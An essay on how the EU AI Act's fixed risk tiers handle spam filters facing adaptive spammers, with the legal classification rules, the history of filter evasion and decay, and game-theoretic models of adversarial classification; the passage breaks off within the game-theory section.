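# Fixed risk tiers and adaptive adversaries in deployed AI systems

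## How AI systems get their risk tier, and why spam filters are in the lowest

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems into risk tiers, which determine the legal duties of the provider (the party that develops a system and places it on the market) and the deployer (the party that uses it in its own work). Systems in the lowest tier carry almost no duties under the Act, and European authorities regularly cite email spam filters as an example.

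The European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024) puts "most AI systems such as spam filters" under minimal risk. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* lists spam filters among the systems that "can be used freely". According to *Risk levels*, by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, spam filters are largely unregulated because they "do not pose any significant risks to society or individuals".

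Spam filters, the authorities' standard example of a system that needs no monitoring, are also under constant attack. Spammers gain when spam reaches an inbox, so they keep rewriting their messages until they get through. This makes them adversaries, meaning people who gain when a system errs or misbehaves and who change their behavior to make that happen.

### The four tiers and the definition of risk

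| Tier | What the Act requires | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | A ban | Social scoring, "nudifier" apps |
| High risk | Checks before sale, human oversight, monitoring and incident reports afterwards | Credit scoring, CV sorting, some medical devices |
| Limited risk | Transparency, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine | Chatbots, generated images |
| Minimal risk | Nothing further; voluntary codes of conduct | Spam filters, video games |

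"Low risk" is shorthand for the bottom two rows. Minimal-risk systems are still subject to the law. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a set of questions and answers on the Act, describes most AI systems as subject to existing legislation "without additional legal obligations", so a company that filters mail must still obey data protection law, for instance.

The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, as the Bundesnetzagentur explains. For a spam filter, both can change after release. The probability depends on how many harmful messages get through, which depends on what adversaries are sending at the time. The severity depends on what those messages contain, which can range from pill advertisements to forged invoices. Measured by this definition, a filter's risk would rise and fall over time.

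Legislators weighed the probability and severity of harm when they drew up the Act's categories. To find a system's tier, a provider only has to determine which category it falls into.

### Two routes into the high-risk tier

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes into the high-risk tier. The first, through product safety law, covers an AI system that is a regulated product (such as a medical device, lift or toy) or a safety component of one, if the product also needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The list is exhaustive, can be extended only by formal amendment, and does not include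 email filtering.

For Annex III, the European Commission calls the system's intended purpose "the only relevant determinant". Intended purpose is the use the provider states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The provider makes the assessment itself before the system goes on the market, and public authorities supervise. Error rates and human review do not affect the tier, so a provider cannot move a listed system to a lower tier just by adding a person who checks the output.

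The draft allows an exemption for listed systems that do only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task. Software that files visa documents into folders can qualify, so long as it does not rank, filter out or hide any of them. Hiding documents, as a spam filter does, would disqualify the visa software, but it has no legal effect in an ordinary mailbox because sorting mail is not listed as a sensitive purpose. Even when a system is considered for the exemption, the Commission provides for no assessment of how much harm it could do beyond checking the stated conditions.

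Under the Act, uses that a provider did not intend but could have predicted are "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the European Commission treats as, by definition, outside the intended purpose. Foreseeability does matter when a provider presents a system as good for nearly everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The Commission will then count those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly when they are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service will not help if the marketing contradicts it. This rule affects providers who describe their systems vaguely, especially general-purpose systems, and has little relevance to a product sold for one narrow job.

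The product route depends less on intention. The European Commission reads the definition of a safety component as covering any component that its provider intends to prevent or reduce danger, or whose failure would endanger health, safety or property. The Commission's example is software that tunes the combustion of a household gas appliance to save energy, which is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. Failure includes false negatives and performance drift, and can come from external influences as well as faults inside the product.

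That test depends on consequences, and adversaries could in principle trigger it. But it applies only inside regulated products, and the Commission excludes "purely financial loss" from what counts as endangerment. Much of the damage from fraudulent email is financial, so a mail filter would probably not meet the test even if it were part of a regulated product.

### The cybersecurity exclusion

Under critical infrastructure, Annex III covers safety components used to run digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. This is the area of the annex where one might most expect to find mail filters, because an attacker trying to get into an electricity company's network may well start with phishing, a fraudulent message that tricks someone into giving up a password or opening a harmful file.

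Within critical infrastructure, systems meant solely for cybersecurity are outside the high-risk tier. The European Commission bases this on a recital of the Act, and its examples include a decoy that attracts attackers and a system "intended to detect suspicious email addresses and identify stolen data". The Commission also excludes components designed solely to prevent damage by third parties. Adversaries are third parties almost by definition, so this exclusion covers tools meant only to stop them. On this reading, a grid operator's phishing filter is not high-risk, however much the operator relies on it.

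The exclusion applies only to critical infrastructure. Under the product route, the European Commission accepts that a cybersecurity component can be a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property. A security module in a connected machine might therefore be high-risk, even though a similar one in a power company's office is not.

All of this rests on a draft that the Commission published on 19 May 2026. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. According to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), a summary of the 18 November meeting of member states' representatives, does not mention a final text. The details could still change, but the reliance on intended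 purpose probably won't, since the Act itself defines that term. The 2026 amendments to the Act also leave some time by postponing the high-risk duties to December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

### How a spam filter scores a message

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter classifies messages as spam or good mail. Engineers give a learning algorithm many messages that people have labelled, and the algorithm learns which features go with which label. The features can be words, links, formatting or the sender's past record.

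The simplest kind of spam filter, called naive Bayes, can use words alone, and its arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. For each word, the filter divides the share of spam that contains it by the share of good mail that contains it. It then multiplies these ratios together.

odds of spam = starting odds × ratio of word 1 × ratio of word 2 × …

("Naive" refers to the assumption that words occur independently of one another within each class. They don't, but the method works tolerably well anyway.)

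In an example with invented numbers, half of all incoming mail is spam, so the starting odds are 1 to 1. The word "prize" occurs in 2% of spam and 0.1% of good mail, a ratio of 20. "Claim" occurs in 3% of spam and 1% of good mail, a ratio of 3. Multiplying the starting odds by both ratios gives a message with both words odds of 60 to 1 of being spam, or a probability of about 98%. If the filter blocks everything above 95%, the message goes to the junk folder.

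Now the spammer adds the word "meeting", which occurs in 1% of spam and 4% of good mail, a ratio of a quarter. The odds fall to 15 to 1 and the probability to just under 94%, so the filter delivers the message, although neither the filter nor the offer has changed. Altering an input so that a classifier gives it the label the adversary wants is called evasion. Modern filters use far more features and more complicated models, but as long as they compare a score with a threshold, the adversary still needs a change that lowers the score without spoiling the message.

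Two measures of a filter's performance are its miss rate, the share of bad items it lets through, and its false-alarm rate, the share of good items it blocks. If a filter receives 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 good ones, and it delivers 20 of the spam messages and blocks 5 of the good ones, its miss rate is 2% and its false-alarm rate is 0.5%.

The threshold trades missed spam against blocked good mail. If the operator responds to the "meeting" trick by lowering the threshold from 95% to 90%, the filter catches the doctored message but also blocks every good message that scores between 90% and 95%. The miss rate may then look as good as before while job offers and hospital letters go to the junk folder. Assessing what adversaries have done to a filter therefore requires both the miss rate and the share of good mail it blocks.

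Both numbers depend on the mail the filter was receiving when they were measured. A 2% miss rate on last year's spam is weak evidence of how well the filter catches spam that people have since written to get past it.

### Where evasion leaves the tier

The Act's terms do not describe evasion well. Misuse means using a system for something other than its intended purpose, but the deployer uses the spam filter as the provider intended, and the spammer only supplies input. A successful evasion does not change the filter's intended purpose, so its tier under the Annex III test stays the same.

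There is a decent argument for putting spam filters in the lowest tier. The spammer causes the harm, and the filter only reduces it. A filter that misses everything leaves its user roughly where they would be with no filter, and the law does not require anyone to have one. But the filter does cause harm when it blocks legitimate mail. People used to a clean inbox may also be less suspicious of what arrives in it, in which case a fraud that gets through does more damage than it would among a hundred obvious ones. How much either effect matters is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between a personal mailbox and a company's accounts department.

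The claim that fixed tiers fail against adaptive adversaries therefore combines four claims, and people who disagree about it may be disagreeing about different ones.

1. **Adaptation worsens the system's performance.** Adaptation is a change in the adversary's conduct in response to the system as deployed. The miss rate or the false-alarm rate has to rise and stay up. This is easiest to believe of a static classifier, one that nobody updates after release. It is much less obvious for a filter that its provider retrains every day.

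2. **The added harm is large enough to belong in another tier.** A few more unwanted advertisements would not do it. The harm would have to be comparable to what the high-risk tier exists to prevent, which is serious harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. If most of the loss is money, a critic also has to argue that the law is wrong to give financial loss so little weight.

3. **The tier rule does not register the change.** The draft guidelines point this way, since the provider judges purpose before release. But other parts of the Act, or other laws, might still respond. It also matters what the tier was measuring to begin with. If legislators put spam filters at the bottom because even a total failure would be tolerable, then adaptation is already in the price and there is nothing to register.

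4. **Monitoring would reveal the change, at acceptable cost.** A filter keeps no list of the spam that it missed, because it took those messages for good mail. Somebody has to find them, through user reports or by checking samples by hand. A duty to do this would also fall on a great many systems that no one is attacking.

If adversaries adapt and a filter gets worse but the extra harm is small, the filter is bad but its tier is still right. If the harm is large and the rule does not account for it, the tier is wrong, but that alone does not justify a duty to monitor the system. If monitoring is too weak or too expensive, it would be better to put the system in a different tier from the start.

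## The record of deployed spam filters since the 1990s

The case against fixed tiers starts from the claim that adversaries make a deployed system worse, and spam is a good test of that claim. Decoy mailboxes have collected spam since 1998, and copies of old filters survive, so researchers can test the filters on the collected spam. They find that a filter left unchanged gets much worse within a few years. Most people's inboxes did not get much worse, because mailbox providers kept changing their filters without being legally required to.

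### Filters that count words

In the late 1990s many mail programs let users write their own rules for discarding junk. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, objected that junk mail changes, so users would have to keep rewriting the rules. They proposed a filter that learns from labelled mail instead. It used naive Bayes, the method of multiplying word ratios described above, and blocked a message only if it rated the message more than 99.9% likely to be junk. They trained it on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 that arrived later. Using words alone, it missed 5.7% of the junk and blocked 6.6% of the good mail. They added about 35 phrases, such as "be over 21", and about 20 other clues, including whether the sender's address ended in .edu and whether the message arrived at night. The miss rate fell to 1.7%, and the filter blocked no good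 mail.

That is a small test, and several of the clues cost a spammer nothing to change. Anyone can send mail in the daytime.

The first spam filter Microsoft shipped learned from mail that 20 users had sorted by hand, and the company left it unchanged for many months. It worked for a while, probably because so few people had it that few spammers cared. As filters spread, spammers learned which words to avoid and which harmless ones to add.

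Word-counting filters became popular after the programmer Paul Graham described his own in *A Plan for Spam* (2002). He had spent six months writing rules by hand. A rule that looked for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam but also blocked 1.2% of his good mail, and the stricter he made his rules, the more good mail he lost. So he trained a filter on about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 good ones. For each new message, the filter combined the spam probabilities of the fifteen words furthest from 50% and blocked the message if the result was above 90%. He counted every word in good mail twice to reduce false alarms. The filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no good mail.

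Graham expected spammers to react. Most earlier techniques, he wrote, had worked like pesticides that breed resistant insects. He had more hope for a filter that keeps learning from its owner's mail, because a misspelling meant to hide a word soon becomes better evidence of spam than the word itself. In *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003), he reported that his filter had missed 4 of about 1,750 spam messages in a month and produced 3 false positives. By August, he reported in *So Far, So Good* (2003), it was still catching more than 99.7% of spam, although spammers were now writing messages to beat filters like his.

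These figures cover only one man's mail, and he kept changing his filter. By January 2003 its training set had grown to around 10,000 messages each of spam and legitimate mail, and he had rewritten how it split text into words.

### Hidden words and padding

Graham pointed out that the only ways to beat a filter that scores messages by their words are to use fewer bad words or add more good ones, and spammers did both.

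Spammers hide bad words by exploiting the difference between the text that the filter processes and the text that appears on screen. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, a 2003 paper on real mail, collected examples such as "v.ia.g.ra" and "Mo|ney Back Guaran|tee". He also found "click here" with HTML comments (notes in a page's code that never appear on screen) between the letters. The recipient sees two ordinary words, while the filter gets fragments that match nothing in its word lists.

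Engineers responded by stripping out the comments before the filter counted words. They also treated the comments as evidence of spam, since honest senders have no reason to put them inside words. Such countermeasures worked better against tricks that allowed few variants. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail, Microsoft's free mail service, spelled out letters as numeric HTML codes. This trick is easy to spot, and its share fell to zero by 2004. Breaking words apart with comments and other tags can take many forms, some hard to detect, and its share rose from 7% to 15% over the same period.

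Padding a message with ordinary English words changes the filter's calculation, as adding "meeting" did in the earlier example. Spammers made these words invisible or inconspicuous on screen, so the sales pitch stayed intact.

At first, spammers could not tell which messages got through, since a blocked message and an ignored one look the same to the sender. According to a history of spam filtering that 150sec republished, they began using tracking pixels, tiny images stored on the sender's server that a mail program fetches when the recipient opens the message. Each variant of a message carried its own pixel, so the spammer could see which variants had reached an inbox. Mail programs now often ask before they load remote images, which cuts off this signal. Spammers could also open accounts at the big mail services and send themselves test messages until one got through. By 2003, Graham noted,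 Assurance Systems would run a customer's mailing through SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, and report whether the filter would block it.

Evading filters took spammers more and more work. Hotmail asked volunteers to sort random samples of their own mail into spam and good mail, and Geoff Hulten of Microsoft compared two sets of that spam from about a year apart. According to notes on his conference talk published by Apache (2004), the foundation that hosts SpamAssassin, the average spam message contained 1.33 tricks in 2003 and 1.73 in 2004. The share of spam messages with obscured words reached 20%, and the share with links to respectable websites, which spammers add to make a message look better, rose from nothing to 10%. These figures are second-hand, and they measure how hard spammers tried, not how often they succeeded. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial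 Classification*, complained that once spammers had learned to beat a filter, defenders' only remedy was to rebuild it by hand, again and again.

### Images, botnets and borrowed reputations

Around 2006 spammers began putting their sales pitches in pictures. The accompanying text was random and harmless, so filters that counted words missed the spam, and software that reads text in images was too slow to run on every incoming message. Mail companies began comparing pictures with known spam pictures. Spammers then varied each copy slightly, or cut the picture into pieces that the mail program put back together.

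In Microsoft's *Today is my 8-year anniversary of fighting spam* (2012), a spam analyst recalled image spam as the first major campaign that was good at evading filters, and said most filters had since adapted. The security company Kaspersky also singled out graphical spam as a feature of 2006. Yet Wang, Irani and Pu (2014) examined 5.5 million spam messages from 1998 to 2013 for *Is Email Business Dying?* and found that fewer than 5% had image attachments at any time.

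Both accounts can be true, because a trick that is rare in the archives can still make up most of the spam that reaches inboxes. If 4% of the spam sent is image spam, and a filter blocks 99% of ordinary spam but hardly any image spam, then image spam will be about four-fifths of the spam that arrives.

Because words were easy to disguise, mail companies also looked at where a message came from. Every sending machine has an IP address, a number that identifies it on the internet, and defenders shared blacklists of addresses known to send spam. Most blacklists changed about once an hour, so some spammers bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from one address before the next update, then moved to another. Others used botnets, networks of hijacked home computers. Specialists broke into the machines and rented them out, in one case for $3 per computer per month. In *Characterizing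 Botnets from Email Spam Records*, Zhuang, Dunagan and colleagues identified hundreds of botnets in Hotmail's spam by looking for machines that took part in the same campaign.

Spammers can also send from addresses that others are reluctant to block, such as Hotmail's servers, which carry mail from millions of honest people. Microsoft's *Goodbye, Spam* (2003) described a new test on the Hotmail sign-up page that made customers retype partly obscured letters, so that programs could not open accounts in bulk. Five years later, Prince's *Warezov Botnet Is Back in the Spam Game* (2008) reported that the Warezov botnet was sending spam through Hotmail, having apparently defeated that kind of test. People in the industry called sending spam through a trusted service "reputation hijacking".

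Sender authentication is meant to detect forged addresses. The owner of a domain, such as a bank, publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, or a key for checking its signature, and the receiving server checks each message against that record. A pass means that the message came from the domain it names, but not that the domain's owner is honest. Spammers at first used Sender ID, one of the early standards, more than legitimate senders did, by registering new domains and publishing valid records for them. The main benefit was that filters could now attach a reputation to a reliable domain name. Human readers benefited less because they could not always tell which domains were legitimate. Apache's notes on a phishing talk from 2004 mention that Bank of America itself was sending mail from bankofamerica1.com, so even a careful customer could not have distinguished the bank from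 an impostor by its domain.

### Neural filters and machine-written spam

Naive Bayes treats each word as separate evidence, so spammers can get past it by padding messages with innocent words. A neural network can learn that "meeting" counts for little in a message that also mentions a prize. Google announced in 2015 that Gmail was using neural networks to catch spam that had been slipping through. According to the company, spam then made up less than 0.1% of the average Gmail inbox, and under 0.05% of wanted mail landed in the spam folder.

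Large language models have since made it easy to write every message differently and in clean prose. This removes the repetition that matching systems rely on and the misspellings that used to warn readers. In 2025 the security company Barracuda, working with university researchers, estimated that AI had written 51% of the spam the company detected that April. The estimate was 14% for business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment. Barracuda's filters had caught every message in that sample, so the figures show how quickly spammers adopted AI but not whether it gets more spam into inboxes.

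### What happened to filters that nobody updated

*Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, 2010) provides the best evidence on filters that go without updates. The researchers ran six releases of SpamAssassin, dating from October 2002 to June 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages that decoy addresses had collected between 1998 and 2010. SpamAssassin checks each message against several hundred rules, adds to the message's score for each rule that matches, and classifies the message as spam if the score passes a threshold, usually 5. Testing old releases on spam from different years let the researchers see how a filter from 2002 would have handled the spam of 2008.

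To track decay, the researchers took the rules that were new in each release and counted how many of them the average message matched each year. The count peaked around the year of release and then fell, for every release except the last, which had only just come out. The decline could be fast. Release 3.2.0, from January 2007, was the best match of any release for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but for under 30% of the spam from 2007, the year people started using it.

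Guerra and colleagues also sorted the messages into four groups according to which releases recognized them.

| Group of spam | Share of archive | Flagged by 2002 release | Flagged by 2004 release | Flagged by 2007 release | Flagged by 2009 release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Classical" spam, probably with undisguised words | 41% | 57% | 83% | 98% | 97% |
| Became the main kind around 2004 | 36% | 7% | 2% | 100% | 99% |
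| Grew from 2007 | 12% | 18% | 1% | 0% | 100% |
| Mostly from before 2002 | 11% | 17% | 2% | 33% | 0% |
| Weighted average | 100% | 30% | 35% | 80% | 87% |

On this test, the 2002 release flags less than a third of the archive. It does especially badly on the type of spam that became most common around 2004 and still made up almost half of all spam in 2010.

An office that installed SpamAssassin in 2002 and never updated it would have done somewhat better than the table suggests, because the researchers switched off blacklists and other outside lookups and tested only the content rules. The newer releases also had an advantage, because their developers had already seen most of the archive.

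It is harder to say how much of the decay came from spammers adapting to filters. Developers write rules for tricks that are common at the time, and common tricks tend to become less common later, so some decay would occur even if spammers ignored filters. Fawcett's data show how much spam changes for reasons unrelated to filters. The vocabulary of the "Nigerian" money scam surged in a single week of 2002, and spam for playing cards picturing Iraq's most wanted men flooded inboxes in April 2003 and then subsided. HTML tricks for disguising words began to decline at the end of 2003, but SpamAssassin's rules against them first appeared in June 2004, so those rules cannot have started the decline, though other filters may have.

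Some changes in spam are difficult to explain as fashion, though. The share of spam with a malformed Outlook message identifier fell from 23% to 1% after SpamAssassin added a rule for it. Readers never see that identifier, so no spammer would drop it to improve sales. Subject lines in capitals fell from 13% to 1%. But illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5% after detection.

*Spam Construction Trends*, by Irwin and Friedman, repeated a 2006 study by Pu and Webb of how many spam tricks die out. Pu and Webb had followed 495 SpamAssassin tests through a large archive and classed 48% of the tricks as extinct, 13% as surviving and 39% as mixed. Using 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007, Irwin and Friedman classed 51% as extinct, 31% as surviving and 18% as mixed. The extinction figures are close, but Irwin and Friedman describe the comparison as severely limited. Pu and Webb had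 not published their sorting method, so Irwin and Friedman had to devise their own, which also counts a trick as extinct if it was consistently absent.

Some spam filter rules keep working even though spammers can read them. The SpamAssassin developer Justin Mason chose one to show this in *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005). It matches an oddity in how some spam marks the boundaries between parts of a message. SpamAssassin is public, yet the rule matched 17.5% of the project's spam from January 2004 to May 2005 and no legitimate mail.

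In 2010, about 40% of spam still matched one of the older SpamAssassin releases better than the newest. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some senders were using old bulk-mail software or still believed that old tricks worked. A developer who updates a filter by deleting old rules may therefore let old spam back in.

### Why most inboxes stayed usable

Over the same years, the filters people used remained effective. *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin*, an undergraduate project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, followed both over two years and found that the filter's effectiveness had not changed much, since developers and spammers had both kept adapting. *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation* tested six open-source filters on 49,086 messages that one person received between August 2003 and March 2004. Each filter classified the messages in order and received the correct label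 after each one, as if the user corrected every mistake. Under those conditions, filters could remove 98% of the spam while losing 0.1% of the legitimate mail.

Filters trained on fresh spam did much better than those trained on spam even a few weeks old. At Hotmail, some techniques worked well on a broad range of stored mail, but spammers adapted within a week of deployment. Hotmail could keep up because of its size. By the mid-2000s it was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message as spam or good, and its engineers could train a new filter from scratch on over a million messages in about an hour.

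Microsoft's *90% less spam in Hotmail, 15% less spam on the Internet* reports that the company had cut spam in the inbox by 90% since a peak in 2006, and from 5% to 3% in the latest year. These are Microsoft's own figures, and they appear to give the share of inbox mail that is spam rather than the miss rate, which is the share of spam that gets past the filter.

A filter's miss rate can be estimated from the share of spam in the inbox. Suppose 80 of every 100 incoming messages are spam. An inbox that is 3% spam then holds the 20 good messages and about 0.6 spam ones, so the filter missed under 1% of the spam. If a 90% cut in inbox spam ended at 3%, the peak was around 30%, which implies a miss rate of about 11%. On these assumptions, Hotmail's filter let through about one spam message in nine in 2006, the year of image spam, and then recovered. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed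 share of spam in incoming mail. If only half is spam, a 3% inbox means a miss rate of about 3%. Fawcett cites one user whose daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90% within a single month.

Surveys from the time are loosely consistent with this account. Pew Research Center's *SPIM, SPAM, SPUM* reported that spam "still swamps our inboxes" after the first US federal anti-spam law took effect in January 2004. Redmond Channel Partner's *Spam Trends* (2005) put spam at 37.7 billion messages a day in 2004, or 49% of all mail, but cited a study in which people found it less annoying than before.

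Microsoft said that spam's share of internet mail had fallen 15% from its 2008 peak, and attributed the fall partly to prosecutions and raids on botnets rather than to filters alone.

### From nuisance to fraud

Spam has included swindles from the start. In 1998, Sahami and colleagues found two dominant kinds of junk mail, pornography and get-rich-quick offers. But for a long time most spam was advertising, and a message the filter missed wasted a few seconds of its reader's time. As late as 2009, according to Radicati Group's *An Analyst Review of Hotmail Anti-Spam Technology* (2010), commercial advertising made up 67% of spam and illicit advertising another 12%. Phishing accounted for 11% and other email fraud for 7%, and the consultancy described fraud as growing quickly.

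Wang and colleagues used software to group the words in their 5.5 million messages into ten topics. Business news was the most common topic before 2004. Software, sex products, free offers and medicines then each led for a time. When the data ended in 2013, the most common topic was one the researchers had named "Account Information", with typical words such as "account", "check" and "important". That looks like phishing, although the researchers chose the name themselves from the list of words.

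Those are shares of the spam sent, and fraud makes up a larger share of what gets through the filters. Graham expected filters to force spammers to drop the sales talk and send only some neutral text and a link. He thought this would put them out of business, because ordinary spam already drew at best 15 responses per million messages and a bland message would draw fewer. He may well have been right about spam that sells pills. But a fraudster who poses as a supplier and sends an accounts department new bank details needs no sales talk and only one reply, and the message looks like ordinary office mail.

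The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 21,442 complaints of business email compromise in 2024, with losses of about $2.8 billion, or roughly $129,000 per complaint. There were nine times as many complaints of phishing and spoofing, but their reported losses came to only about $70 million. These totals cover only reported cases, and they include mail sent from genuine accounts that criminals had taken over, which a filter may be unable to distinguish from the owner's.

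Recipients are not a dependable second check either. According to Apache's notes, the anti-spam company MailFrontier asked more than 83,000 survey respondents to tell fraudulent sites from real ones. Only 13.8% got every answer right, and 26.7% got every answer wrong.

A filter's miss rate can therefore fall while the harm from its misses grows. In the AI Act's terms, the harm became less probable but more severe. Most of it is financial loss, which does not count as endangerment under the draft guidelines.

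### Messages that nobody counted

Filters don't record the spam they miss, so the archive studies rely on mail sent to decoy addresses, all of which is spam by definition. Decoys receive no legitimate mail, so the archives can't be used to measure how many legitimate messages a filter would have blocked. The archives also probably contain very little targeted fraud, the most expensive kind of spam, because someone who has looked up a company's suppliers in order to impersonate one does not write to a decoy.

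Hotmail's volunteers provided better evidence because they labelled random samples of real mail. But a fraud convincing enough to deceive its victim could also deceive a volunteer, who would label it as good mail and so help train the next filter to accept it.

Operators also choose what to publish. Microsoft published its inbox figures when they had improved, and put the improvement in the headline. No operator has to publish figures after a bad year or report how much wanted mail it lost.

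There is no comparison group either. Guerra and colleagues came close by freezing old filters, but the spam in their archive came from people trying to beat the filters of the day. If every mail company had stopped updating in 2002, spammers would have had less reason to change, and the 2002 rules might have stayed effective longer. The archive shows how a neglected filter performs when everyone else keeps updating. That is a realistic case for a small office with an old filter, which gets worse as spammers and much larger companies respond to each other, even if no spammer has heard of the office.

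### Why operators monitored without a legal duty

When a spam filter fails, its users see the result the same day and can move to another service, so mail companies competed on filtering. Microsoft's 2003 announcement presented spam filtering as a reason to choose its MSN service. It included praise from an executive at *Good Housekeeping* and mentioned the magazine's seal of approval for MSN 8. In a 2004 talk, according to Apache's notes, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig listed internet providers' efforts to become the spam-free one among the remedies that had failed. The later Hotmail figures suggest that he dismissed competition too early.

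Operators also pressured one another to stop spam. If a provider's customers sent spam, usually because their computers were infected, other companies could blacklist the provider's servers, which would also block mail from honest customers. Richard Clayton described at the same conference how the British provider Demon found infected customers. It searched its server logs for customers with an unusual number of failed deliveries (40 a day was enough), since spammers' address lists contain many dead addresses. When Demon first switched the system on, it found about 40 infected customers every day. Demon did this because being blacklisted was an immediate problem for its business, although no regulator had asked it to.

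These incentives only cover failures that someone notices and blames on the operator. Recipients easily notice an advertisement in the inbox, but they can miss a good message in the junk folder because they have no reason to look for it. Graham pointed out that misfiled good messages become more dangerous as filters improve, since people stop checking a folder that is nearly always right. Fraud victims may discover the fraud weeks later, and may blame the fraudster or themselves before the filter.

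The incentives are also strongest for companies whose customers can easily leave. An office that installed an open-source filter on its own server had no such customers. SpamAssassin's developers published new rules, but somebody in the office had to install them.

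## Theory of one round between a classifier and its adversary

Developers fitted the old SpamAssassin releases to spam already in circulation, and each release got worse as spam changed. A designer could instead predict how spammers will respond to a filter and build it to withstand that response. If such a filter kept working without updates, a single assessment at release might be enough. Researchers have studied this case with game theory since at least 2004, mostly in single-round models, where each side moves once, but repeated play raises further problems.

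### The cheapest disguise

Dalvi and colleagues modelled a spammer who looks for the lowest-cost change that gets a message past a filter. In their model, a message x is a list of features (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), for example one per word, recording whether the message contains that word. The spammer can change feature i from xᵢ to xᵢ′ at a cost Wᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′). These costs add up to W(x, x′), the manipulation cost of turning x into x′, which includes any value the message loses as an advertisement. The spammer gains ΔU_A when a message that the filter would have blocked is delivered.

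The filter uses naive Bayes. Logarithms turn its multiplication of word ratios into addition, so each feature adds an amount LO(xᵢ) to the message's log odds of being spam, LO(x). The filter blocks the message if LO(x) is above a threshold LT, which depends on how much the owner minds each kind of mistake. The message exceeds the threshold by

gap(x) = LO(x) − LT

The spammer then chooses new feature values so as to

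minimize W(x, x′), subject to Σ [LO(xᵢ) − LO(xᵢ′)] ≥ gap(x)

where Σ means the sum over all features. Dalvi and colleagues call the solution the minimum cost camouflage, MCC(x). The spammer sends MCC(x) if the filter would block x and W(x, MCC(x)) is less than ΔU_A, and otherwise sends x unchanged. A(x) stands for whichever version the spammer sends.

The earlier message with "prize" and "claim" had odds of 60 to 1, and the filter blocked anything above 95%, or 19 to 1. The natural logarithms of these odds are 4.09 and 2.94, so the adversary must lower the message's log odds by at least 1.15 to get it through. Adding "meeting" lowers them by 1.39, which is enough. Deleting "claim" would lower them by only 1.10, which is not enough, and would also spoil the offer.

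Finding the exact cheapest combination among thousands of words is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. A spammer can still find a nearly exact answer by rounding the log odds, and can do so in under five milliseconds per message when only adding words.

The designer of the filter then responds. Honest senders do not disguise their mail in this model, so only one quantity needs correcting, the probability that a spammer sends a given message x′:

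P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every original x for which A(x) = x′

P(x | spam) is the share of undisguised spam that looks like x, and P_A(x′ | spam) is the share that looks like x′ after spammers have disguised their messages. Suppose spammers' only disguise is adding the word "meeting". In the invented figures used earlier, "prize", "claim" and "meeting" occurred together in 0.0006% of spam and 0.00004% of good mail before anyone used the disguise, for odds of 15 to 1. Now every spammer whose message contains "prize" and "claim" adds "meeting". The combination becomes a hundred times more common in spam, the odds rise to 1,500 to 1, and the filter blocks the message.

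Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. They gave the spammer 20 points for a delivered message and subtracted 1 for each changed word, so a spammer could change about 20 words. They treated blocking a legitimate message as ten times worse than delivering spam.

| Filter and spammer | Spam missed, of 481 | Good mail blocked, of 2,412 |
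|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, no disguise | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, spammer adds words | 481 | 2 |
| Adjusted filter, spammer adds words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary filter, spammer swaps in synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Adjusted filter, spammer swaps in synonyms | 164 | 1 |

Once the spammer could add words, the ordinary filter missed every spam message, while the adjusted filter did as well as if the spammer had done nothing. But the designer moved last in this experiment. The simulated spammers targeted the ordinary filter and did not know that an adjusted one existed. Both sides also knew each other's costs exactly. The result shows that a designer can repair a filter after an attack whose logic the designer understands, but the experiment did not test how the repaired filter would do if spammers could study it.

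### A filter that spammers can study

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, modeled spam filtering as a Stackelberg game. The designer commits to a filter, and the spammers see it and then alter their mail.

The filter is a list of weights w, one per feature, and a message's spam score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. Senders replace message xᵢ with a version ẋᵢ that minimizes

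cᵢ × ℓ(score of ẋᵢ) + (ρ/n) × ½‖ẋᵢ − xᵢ‖²

The first term multiplies the senders' loss ℓ, which grows with the spam score, by the importance cᵢ of the message. In the second term, ‖ẋᵢ − xᵢ‖ is the distance between the old features and the new ones, n is the number of messages, and ρ sets how heavily the change is penalized. The solution is the senders' best response, the change that benefits them most given the filter in place. Every message shifts directly against the filter's weights, and it shifts further if ρ is low. The designer can calculate this shift in advance and choose the weights that work best after it.

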